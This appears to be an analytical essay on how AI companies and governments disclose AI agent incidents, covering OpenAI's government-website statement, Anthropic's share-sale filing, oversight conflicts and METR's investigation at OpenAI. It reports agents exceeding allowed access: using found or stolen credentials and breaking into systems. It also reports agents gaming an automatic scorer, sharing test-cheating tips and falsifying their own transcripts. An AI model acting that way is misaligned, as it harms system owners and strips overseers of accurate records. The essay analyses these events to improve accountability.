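Fear of a rush makes more sense when people gain by acting before others do. On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on investments it had sold, and customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. They had good reason to hurry, because anyone who came late risked finding the bank closed. In AI incidents, people rarely gain by acting before others. If one user replaces an access token today, another can still replace theirs tomorrow. The main exception is an unfixed flaw, where attackers and defenders race each other, and the restricted fourth layer already covers that.

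### OpenAI's statement on government websites

A statement can be accurate in every sentence and still give readers a milder impression than the facts support. On Friday 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on several US government websites. The New York Times reported on the incidents the same day, and Transluce, the laboratory that had traced agents through public web records, described its own findings.

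| Agency | OpenAI's account | What others reported |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets | Models accessed public information on two websites | Agents reposted SEC data on an online forum |
| Census Bureau | Models accessed public data | An agent used login credentials it had found online |
| Education Department | Still investigating | Agents tried to hack a civil-rights website and failed |
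| Justice Department and several state governments | Reviewing Transluce's report | Agents used sites in unintended ways and sometimes broke usage policies; not all were clearly OpenAI's |

OpenAI confirmed the forum posts and the Census login, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* dates that confirmation to Saturday.

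In the Associated Press account of Friday's statement, as WVIA published it, OpenAI said it had found no use of SEC credentials, no access to SEC accounts or non-public information, no changes to the agency's data or systems, and no evidence of a compromise or vulnerability. The account doesn't mention the Census login. A reader could therefore learn on Friday that agents had not used credentials at the SEC without learning that an agent had used them at the Census Bureau. The login probably did little harm, since the Commerce Department, which runs the Census Bureau, said that the data was public, but it is the most informative fact in the case for anyone studying how the models behave.

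Lists of what an agent did not reach are useful, and the SEC needed one, but they deserve suspicion when they are longer than the account of what the agent did. A company's statement that it found "no evidence" also means little unless the company says where it looked and whether the logs still existed.

Mild vocabulary is another common sign. OpenAI's spokesperson spoke of "misaligned model activity" and said that most of it involved "routine research tasks". That wording is fair for an agent reading a public web page but too mild for one using somebody else's login. A reader can test such phrases by asking whether the company would still use them if an unknown person had done the same thing.

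Outsiders can also exaggerate. The title *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026) suggests a break-in, but the agents are known to have obtained only public data. On 25 September, the Associated Press reported that the agents on the Education Department's site appeared to come from OpenAI. Transluce's full report, published five days later, was more careful. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US and Canadian Government Sites* (2026), it did "not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI", though the tactics matched earlier activity linked to the company. The agents had made more than 200,000 requests to the department's site on 17 June, including one basic attempt to trick its database into bypassing a filter. Transluce did not tell the department until 25 September, the same day the press reported the story. Researchers also benefit from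 attention, so their decisions about disclosure deserve the same scrutiny.

### Blame and timing

A company can also protect its reputation by describing a partner's mistake in more detail than its own. Anthropic accurately attributed its models' break-ins to Irregular's faulty test setup, but a balanced account would also include what Anthropic did to check the setup before running the models.

Release dates are harder to interpret. Stefano DellaVigna and Joshua Pollet found in 2009 that share prices initially reacted about 15% less to earnings announced on a Friday than on other days, with more of the reaction coming later. A company may therefore prefer to release bad news on a Friday. OpenAI's statement came on a Friday, but so did the New York Times story, so the newspaper may have determined when OpenAI released it.

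The timing of OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules in September is similarly ambiguous. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) points out that the call came after Reuters reported that the company's agents had used more than 10 previously undisclosed websites to communicate. The call gave journalists something else to write about. But on the same day, California's governor signed two bills that OpenAI supported, which is also a natural moment to publish a position on regulation. One convenient date proves very little, but outsiders could look for a pattern if a company published both the discovery date and the release date of every incident.

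### OpenAI's reasons for the pace

On 4 September the Nightingale Collective reported that agents had left about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German software developers' wiki that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents had used the wiki to share tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed what it called the "wiki incident", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI compared the incident to cases it had already disclosed and argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say what it had known about the wiki or when it had learned of it.

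The argument about standards has some force. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into any category in the EU code of practice. Without a standard, OpenAI had no clear duty to publish, although it could have done so voluntarily. It then wrote its own standard, a framework published on 16 September with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour. The framework includes target dates that outsiders can hold the company to, at least for cases that do not affect third parties.

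About the government websites, Altman conceded that OpenAI had not been as fast as it would have liked. He said it was trying to "balance our desire for transparency with gaining a clear understanding" and was dealing with the most severe cases first. OpenAI also pointed out that notifying an organisation does not mean a security incident took place. Both points are reasonable for a review of 50 petabytes of records, and Transluce's trouble with attribution shows how hard it can be to work out whose agent did what.

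The need to understand what happened is a weaker reason to withhold facts that OpenAI had already established. It knew enough to notify the agencies in the weeks before 25 September. Unless an agency had asked for time, the company could have published a short notice naming the agencies and giving a date for the full account, with little loss of accuracy.

Employees may have seen the incident very differently from the public. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a Time magazine quotation from a staff member, who said that the attack felt like a big warning shot externally, "but internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The quotation is anonymous and third-hand, but it fits the activity in May and June that OpenAI later acknowledged.

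### Whether it pays to break your own bad news

Psychologists say that people "steal thunder" when they reveal damaging information about themselves before an opponent can. Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle tested this in 1993 with mock trials. Jurors judged a defendant less harshly when his own lawyer, rather than the other side, raised the damaging evidence first. In 2005, Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found a similar effect for organisations. Participants found an organisation more credible if it announced its own crisis, and those who found it more credible thought the crisis less severe. An-Sofie Claeys, Verolien Cauberghe and Mario Pandelaere offered another explanation in 2016, that people pay less attention to bad publicity when the company has already told them the news.

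In a 2003 experiment by Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Kipling Williams, the effect disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the defence was using this tactic. AI companies have plenty of critics who would point out a company's use of it.

These experiments also compare a party that discloses first with one that someone else exposes. None includes a company whose secret is never exposed. They are evidence that the concealment penalty P in the earlier reporting test is above zero, but they don't measure q, the chance that the incident comes out. A cynical manager could accept every result and still keep quiet about an incident that nobody else is likely to find.

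Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited. Shelley Wigley (2011) compared news coverage of four public figures involved in sex scandals and found that the two who disclosed the scandal themselves received fewer and more favorable reports. But the scandals differed in many other ways, which could also explain the difference in coverage. The share-price study by Amir, Levi and Livne has a similar weakness, since companies tended to disclose their milder cyberattacks.

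A more encouraging case is the University of Michigan's hospitals, which from 2001 told patients about medical errors and offered compensation where the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues found in 2010 that new legal claims had fallen from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no comparison hospitals, and claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. The compensation may also have mattered more than the candour. This suggests that an early admission by an AI company works better with an offer to repair the damage.

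### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the United States must describe their material risks in regular SEC filings and can face legal liability for misleading descriptions. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these filings cover the harm that AI systems actually do.

They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. They sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, such as privacy violations and security vulnerabilities. For each incident, they checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident and whether it did so in its next filing. Only 1,901 incidents involved a company with suitable filings both before and after.

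In 50% of these cases, the company disclosed the type of risk neither before nor after the incident. In 44.5% it did so both before and after, and in 5.2% only after. For example, filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had covered the type of risk involved when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

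Filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. They also missed 42% of fraud incidents, which mostly hurt the people scammed and rarely the company whose system the scammers used. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies tend to disclose a harm in their filings when somebody can make them pay for it.

Companies reported only 1.7% of the 1,901 incidents. When they had already disclosed the right type of risk, they usually left the passage unchanged or reworded it without adding anything specific. Coverage has improved, however, with the share of missed incidents falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

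The study counts a general warning about inaccurate chatbots as covering a particular chatbot's failure, so the true coverage is probably lower. A company that didn't cover an incident didn't necessarily break the law, because the incident may have been too small to matter to investors. The databases rely on news reports, so they leave out whatever companies have kept hidden. AI models did most of the sorting, though they agreed closely with a human on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. The biggest gap for the incidents of 2026 is that the study excludes unlisted companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

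### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic began to close part of that gap on 26 October, when it published the registration document for its first sale of shares to the public. It might raise as much as $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, which relies on Reuters.

A sale of this size gives a company a strong reason to be candid. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a material falsehood or omission in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If they paid $100 billion for shares that then fell by 5% because of an incident left out of the document, they could claim up to $5 billion, compared with the $200 million penalty that was enough to make reporting worthwhile in the earlier example.

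The sale also gives the company reasons to play incidents down. Every 1% off the price would cost Anthropic $1 billion of the money it hopes to raise. Employees who own shares also benefit from a higher price. US law restricts how a company may promote a share sale before it files, so lawyers tend to keep all public statements short. When Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had submitted a confidential draft, it published little more than that fact and the legal basis for the notice. But these restrictions don't prevent a company from reporting an incident. Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins on 30 July, while the draft was with the SEC.

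In the October document, Anthropic said that four of its models had entered outside computer systems during tests, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. These failures seem to be largely the break-ins that Anthropic had already announced, with more detail for investors, although NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* calls them "previously undisclosed". In one case, an early version of a model, stuck on an impossible task, used a stored password to become an administrator of somebody else's system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and reached one person's private data.

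In the filing, Anthropic repeated its explanation about the test setup and reported no evidence that the models had coordinated or tried to evade oversight. But it also included the damaging facts, and it is legally liable if it got them wrong. The day before the filing, it disclosed another case, in which Claude had bypassed a paywall to get public voter counts for the state of Georgia. Anthropic may have wanted to publish known incidents before the sale, or the timing may be a coincidence.

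Anthropic also warned that its models could gain access to other people's systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges of this kind over the misuse of its users' data. Anthropic's warning is less likely to mislead investors this way, because the filing also reports that such access has occurred.

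The length of the risk section is a poor measure of candour. It grew from about 80 pages in the September draft to 93 in October, but its share of the document fell from 31% to 28%. A long list of warnings also protects the company by making it harder for investors to claim later that they weren't warned. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played down the danger to sound like a normal company, even though it mentioned existential risk.

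A listed company's size can make an incident look unimportant. If Anthropic were valued at $2 trillion, an incident that cost it $1 billion would reduce its value by 0.05%. The company could reasonably argue that the cost was immaterial, even though California's law treats property damage above $1 billion as catastrophic. Investors might still care about what the incident implied for future models.

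## Checking the government's own conflicts of interest

An incident report that reaches a government office helps the public only if officials act on it or pass it on, but the government's other interests can give them reasons to do neither.

| Official interest | Decision it can distort | What an observer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting the AI industry | How strictly to enforce the rules | Whether officials attach deadlines and penalties to their demands |
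| Buying AI models | Whether to suspend or criticise a supplier | Whether favoured and unfavoured suppliers get the same treatment after similar incidents |
| Competing with other countries | Whether to restrict a model or leave it alone | Whether officials publish the evidence for their decision |
| Wanting a dangerous capability for security use | Whether to reveal a software flaw so that its maker can fix it | How many flaws agencies keep secret, and for how long |
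| Avoiding blame for weak public systems | What to publish about an incident, and when | Who runs the review, and whether its findings come out |

None of these interests proves that a decision was wrong, since a minor incident may deserve a mild response and some secrets are worth keeping. But outsiders should ask an official with such an interest for more evidence, just as they would ask a company.

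### Promoting an industry while policing it

In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had submitted visa applications and a false murder tip, the White House's Super Intelligence Force declared that notifying victims and repairing harm were a mandatory national security duty. RMF24's Polish report *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* says the force's head, Jay Clayton, demanded that Anthropic immediately be fully transparent with everyone involved, including the public. The force said it would not tolerate late reports but named no penalty for them. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* also found no mention of how officials would monitor compliance.

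Clayton, who is also Director of National Intelligence, said Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). His force is also meant to promote American AI. When President Trump announced it, he said its purpose was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said the goal is to keep winning and to do so responsibly, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

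The force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting on 15 October, according to a White House account reported in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. It has 120 days to make recommendations and may still propose some. Clayton has said that mandatory reporting is under consideration, and Kupor wants officials to verify companies' safety claims themselves. If the force recommends mandatory reporting without a deadline or a penalty, the promotional aim has probably prevailed.

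### BSE and the campaign of reassurance

British officials faced a similar conflict over BSE, or mad cow disease. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible for both the farming industry and food safety. Its vets identified the new cattle disease in November 1986, and a month later one of them warned colleagues that it could badly damage exports and might affect people. For the first half of 1987, the ministry restricted what its veterinary service could tell outsiders.

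In February 1989 a committee under the zoologist Richard Southwood concluded that the risk to humans from BSE was remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. Ministers and officials repeated the conclusion for years as if it were settled science, and mostly left out the warning. In May 1990, after a cat had died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

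On 20 March 1996 the government announced that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain illness, and that they had probably caught it from infected cattle. The new form has since killed 178 people in Britain.

A public inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips reported in October 2000 that the government had not lied. It found that ministers and officials had sincerely believed the risk was remote, and had campaigned to reassure people because they were so anxious to prevent an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry called that campaign a mistake and found that the public felt betrayed in 1996. It also thought that openness in 1987 would have led vets to refer more cases to the ministry, which might have led to earlier countermeasures.

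The Phillips Inquiry did not find that the ministry had a policy of favouring farmers over consumers, which counts against treating BSE as a simple case of regulatory capture. But reassurance can do harm even when officials are sincere. From November 1989 the government banned cattle brains, spinal cord and some other tissues from human food. People who believed the message that beef was safe took less care over the ban, and in 1995 inspectors were still finding spinal cord attached to carcasses.

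Patrick van Zwanenberg and Erik Millstone judged the ministry more harshly in 2001. They argued that its reassurances made it harder to take precautions, because tightening the rules would look like an admission that beef had been unsafe. On either account, an observer could have compared the ministers' statements with the Southwood report and noticed that the statements left out the report's warning.

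### The Pentagon as a customer

The Super Intelligence Force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, to design the federal reporting channel. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, the White House wants him to develop ways for AI laboratories to give the government early warnings and systematic notice of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". (A jailbreak is a technique for getting around a model's safeguards.) CNA reports no official reason for choosing him, but a sensible reason would be that the Pentagon has technical staff and can handle classified evidence.

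The Pentagon is also a large customer. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI received $200 million defence contracts (Defense One, 2026). In June 2026 Trump ordered the intelligence agencies to buy AI faster (ExecutiveBiz, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, 2026). A customer in a hurry to buy may not want to hear that a model ignores its limits, and its supplier may be reluctant to say so. A company that reports an incident to the Pentagon could lose a contract, in addition to the other drawbacks of reporting.

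The conflict can also make officials too severe. In February, Anthropic refused to lift all safeguards on the military's use of its Claude models, citing mass surveillance and weapons that fire without human involvement. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). If Anthropic reports an incident through a channel the Pentagon designed, outsiders may wonder whether the government's response reflects the incident or the earlier dispute. Comparing that response with the treatment of a similar incident at OpenAI or Google would help them judge, but only if the reports are eventually published.

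### China and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Trump has rejected calls for more regulation, arguing that it would hinder the United States in competing with China. In spring 2026, he delayed an executive order on voluntary reporting of advanced AI releases, saying he did not want to threaten the American lead (Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026)). Weeks later, his administration forced a leading American model off the market.

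Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to selected partners. At 1 pm on 12 June, officials called the company and ordered it to withdraw both models, citing a national security threat but giving no details, according to a source quoted in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*. The source said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. By 5:30 pm the Commerce Department had sent a letter imposing export controls.

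The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The government therefore caused the suspension, although Anthropic decided how to comply. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* also reported that the administration had forced the shutdown.

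The government's fears are less clear. Anthropic traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* mentioned a different reason, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. The White House adviser David Sacks said that the administration had acted "reluctantly", after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not been cooperative about fixing the jailbreak.

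In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it, according to S&P Global (2026). The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. An essay in the Harvard Law Review questioned whether export law covers access to a model.

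Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit code. If that is correct, the order did little to keep that ability from China. However, Anthropic was defending its own product, and officials may have had secret evidence. Asked whether he had seen the company as a security threat, Trump told Axios (2026), "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe."

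Competition with China thus served as a reason to leave AI companies alone and, within weeks, as a reason to shut a model down in an afternoon. Because the same argument can support either decision, outsiders can learn little from it about why officials chose one of them. They would need the evaluation that Kessler mentioned to find out.

The resolution of the dispute also mixed safety with other government interests. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government expanded early access to some models, dedicated staff and significant computing power for testing and research. These promises may well make the models safer, and Anthropic presented them as an extension of earlier cooperation, but they are also valuable to a government that wants to use the models itself.

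### Keeping software flaws for later use

The October federal guidance asks developers to share details of control incidents with the National Security Agency, among others. The agency says its work covers both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity (NSA (2026)). An incident report may reveal an unknown flaw in widely used software, like the one OpenAI's agents exploited in Artifactory. The agency's cybersecurity staff would want the software's maker to fix the flaw, while its intelligence staff might prefer to use it against foreign computers.

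The US government makes that choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current rules the White House published in November 2017. An agency that obtains a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat, which the National Security Agency runs. Other agencies have five business days to respond. If agencies disagree about whether to reveal the flaw and can't settle the matter among themselves, a board with members from ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. The board weighs the danger to users against the flaw's value for spying, policing or military operations, and considers the effects on companies and foreign relations. The government normally tells the software maker within seven business days of a decision to reveal the flaw. A decision to keep it secret has to be reconsidered every year.

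Critics object that the agency that runs the secretariat has the most to gain from keeping flaws secret. In 2016 Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, two former White House officials, recommended moving the secretariat to the Department of Homeland Security. A bill to make that department the chair failed in Congress.

Critics also say that agencies can avoid the process. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. It did not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details. The 2017 rules still exempt some flaws covered by agreements with outside partners.

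Keeping a software flaw secret can do great harm. The National Security Agency reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before somebody stole its tools. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and the thieves published the tools a month later. In May the WannaCry attack used the flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers, and British hospitals had to cancel appointments.

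Much of the argument depends on how likely somebody else is to find the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used different data and put the figure at 15–20%. If these rates held for five years, outsiders would find about 25% of the flaws on the first estimate and 56–67% on the second. AI probably raises the rate. In Anthropic's tests, many less capable models identified the same flaws as Fable 5, though the testers knew what they were looking for.

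The White House (2026) says the administration has also created Gold Eagle, a programme in which the Pentagon works with industry to coordinate the response to software flaws. This should favour fixing flaws over keeping them, but outsiders cannot yet see how the two procedures fit together.

An AI developer can largely remove the conflict by reporting a flaw to the software's maker and the government at the same time. OpenAI reported the Artifactory flaw directly to JFrog in July, so no agency had to decide whether to tell JFrog.

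### Australia's unpublished findings

When an AI agent breaks into a public system, the government is a victim, but it may also be at fault for leaving the system open. Services Australia was in this position after OpenAI told it about the break-in at its Medicare statistics portal.

On 18 September, staff in the responsible minister's office were worried that OpenAI might announce the breach first. The agency's head of information security, Garrett McDonald, wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement", according to documents described by Information Age. This was a reasonable request, since the two sides might otherwise have contradicted each other. But the portal had been offline for three days, so protecting it from copycat attacks was no longer a strong reason for silence. The next day, an official in the minister's office suggested informing Australia's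 AI Safety Institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

A briefing for the minister stated that there was no evidence that anyone had accessed credentials, although staff were still checking the logs. As with the Southwood report, the reassuring conclusion reached more people than the doubt about it.

The government then commissioned a rapid review, which the prime minister's department ran with several other bodies, including Services Australia. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), which relies partly on the Guardian, reports that on 10 November Prime Minister Albanese accepted and published all 18 recommendations but did not publish the findings. It reports no official reason for withholding the findings. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) adds that the official statement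 called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. The public therefore knows how the government judged OpenAI but not what the review found, if anything, about the government's own agencies.

Security may justify withholding some findings, for example if other old portals have the same flaw, but it would be a poor reason to withhold an account of how the warning moved through the government. Ministers might also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with the industry. Albanese had been trying to attract AI investment (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, 2026).

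The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime (HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*). Services Australia was the obvious organisation to report one. It may have held back because it did not think OpenAI had broken the law, but a police investigation would also have examined how the portal came to be open.

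### Why some reports should stay confidential

The RAISE Act keeps New York's incident reports from the public by exempting them from the state's freedom of information law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). From 2028 a state office must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report of anonymised, combined information, so an incident in January 2027 may not appear even in a total for a year or more. Bot Mutiny gives no official reason for the exemption. California's legislature, which passed a similar one in SB 53, said publishing such reports could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

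Confidentiality also makes companies more willing to report. In the earlier example, reporting an incident cost a company $50 million, and an unreported incident had a 20% chance of becoming public. Suppose $30 million of the cost comes from publicity and the other $20 million from the investigation and repairs. A confidential report then costs the company $26 million on average ($20 million plus a 20% chance of losing the other $30 million). Silence costs an average of $10 million (20% of $50 million) plus 20% of the concealment penalty P. Reporting is cheaper once P exceeds $80 million, compared with $200 million if every report becomes public.

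Secrecy of this kind makes sense only alongside a separate duty to warn victims. It also differs from a promise not to use a report against the company that sent it, because a government could make that promise and still publish the facts, though publication could still lead to lawsuits and lost customers. The Australian review recommended exploring such a promise, modelled on existing "Limited Use" protections, which restrict what agencies may do with information that companies volunteer about cyberattacks.

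### Dividing the work and limiting the secrecy

Britain responded to BSE and other food scares by separating food safety oversight from promotion of the industry. The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000, outside the agriculture ministry and with the legal power to publish its advice to ministers. In 1974 the US Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

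AI oversight mostly lacks this separation. The Super Intelligence Force combines both jobs, the main US testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, and Australia's AI Safety Institute is part of the industry department. Albanese has promised a new AI safety regulator but has not yet said how independent it will be. Separation also has limits, because both bodies usually answer to the same president or prime minister. An oversight body's power to publish without a minister's permission may matter more than whether it is a separate organisation.

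Time limits on secrecy require fewer resources. For example, an incident report could become public after a year unless a named official renewed the secrecy and recorded the reason. The annual review of secret software flaws is a weaker version, since it happens in private and agencies can keep renewing the secrecy.

Reporting to legislatures has already made information public. The Medicare emails came out because Australian senator Fatima Payman asked for them, and Kessler revealed how the Fable 5 order was made because members of Congress questioned him. But legislators have to know what to ask for, and a majority that supports the government may prefer not to ask.

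Published totals help if they include what officials withheld. In 2015 the National Security Agency announced that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws it had reviewed, but did not say whether it had used them first. Congress later required annual figures. The first public count showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had reviewed in earlier years, but not how many it still held. New York's totals could have a similar gap. A more useful report would give the number of incidents received, in how many of them officials checked that the victims knew, and the usual delay. However, there are so few large developers that readers may be able to guess which company an anonymous entry describes.

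Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, can read classified records and report to Congress. An inspector general could compare what the Pentagon learned from an AI developer with what it passed on. But their jobs are not secure. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. The White House has no inspector general, so no single inspector general covers the whole Super Intelligence Force.

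## Establishing what happened

Anyone who wants to know what an AI agent did usually has to ask the company that ran it. The company holds the logs and models and employs most of the people who can interpret them. It can shape the account without lying, by choosing which records to search, which dates to cover and which questions to answer.

### What an investigator needs

An outside investigator needs evidence that hasn't been altered since the incident. Preserving it is harder with AI agents than with most machines, because an agent may be able to edit the records of its own actions. The October federal guidance therefore asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, as Hoefer points out. The investigator also needs access to staff and to the model's records, the right to publish findings that the company dislikes, and funding that the company can't withdraw.

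In late July the evaluator METR set out questions that an investigation of an AI agent's misbehaviour should try to answer. They included whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

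### Six days at OpenAI

METR then carried out a narrow investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

The evidence was fairly well preserved. OpenAI had copied the agents' message board on 20 July. By then agents had administrator access to the system that held it, so Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that some messages had changed, though they thought it unlikely.

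Access improved only because the investigators kept asking. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, then about 200 more. The investigators traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and found that most came from agents whose transcripts they had not received. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, including some duplicates, which raised coverage to a little over 90%. OpenAI chose these transcripts using a simple search that the investigators could check.

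The investigators learned only on their last visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They would have missed this under the original plan, which was for a single two-day visit. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back twice, but a company with more to hide could have kept to the single visit.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not use. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers had no access either. Restricting access to such a model is prudent, but METR had originally wanted to learn, among other things, what the model would have done in slightly different conditions, and nobody can test that unless somebody runs it under supervision.

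Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

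The largest gap in the investigation was its scope. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. This scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards and the way it had handled the incident. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers about the agents and the data, but they didn't investigate the company itself, so their report can't explain why OpenAI's responders let the tests continue on 27 June.

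OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. A private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, of which OpenAI allowed 30. The statement about redactions on the report's first page was a useful safeguard against this. One of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot in a personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published on Planned Obsolescence.

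METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI couldn't cut METR's funding, but it could refuse to let METR investigate again. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, though they stood by their conclusions.

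In the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, readers disagreed about whether to call the investigation independent. One commenter argued that it could not be called independent because OpenAI had editorial control, while another thought the report was limited but much better than having only the company's version. The term OpenAI used in its July statement, "third-party assessment", fits best, because the investigators reached their own conclusions but OpenAI decided which topics those conclusions could cover.

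### Where the two accounts differ

METR and OpenAI published on the same day, 26 August. OpenAI had drawn partly on METR's work, while METR had not seen OpenAI's report. Their accounts agree on the main events but not on several points that affect how alarming the attack looks:

| Question | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents took part? | About 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack | No total |
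| What did the agents mainly want? | To learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it | To find solutions to their tasks |
| Did they falsify records? | Yes, in small tests, in about 7% of transcripts | They tried, but did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors see |
| How unusual was the behaviour? | Over 90% of agents already established on the board soon joined the attack | An "outlier scenario" with a rare combination of causes |
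| How many test tasks were impossible? | 30–40%, by the test designers' estimate | No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) |

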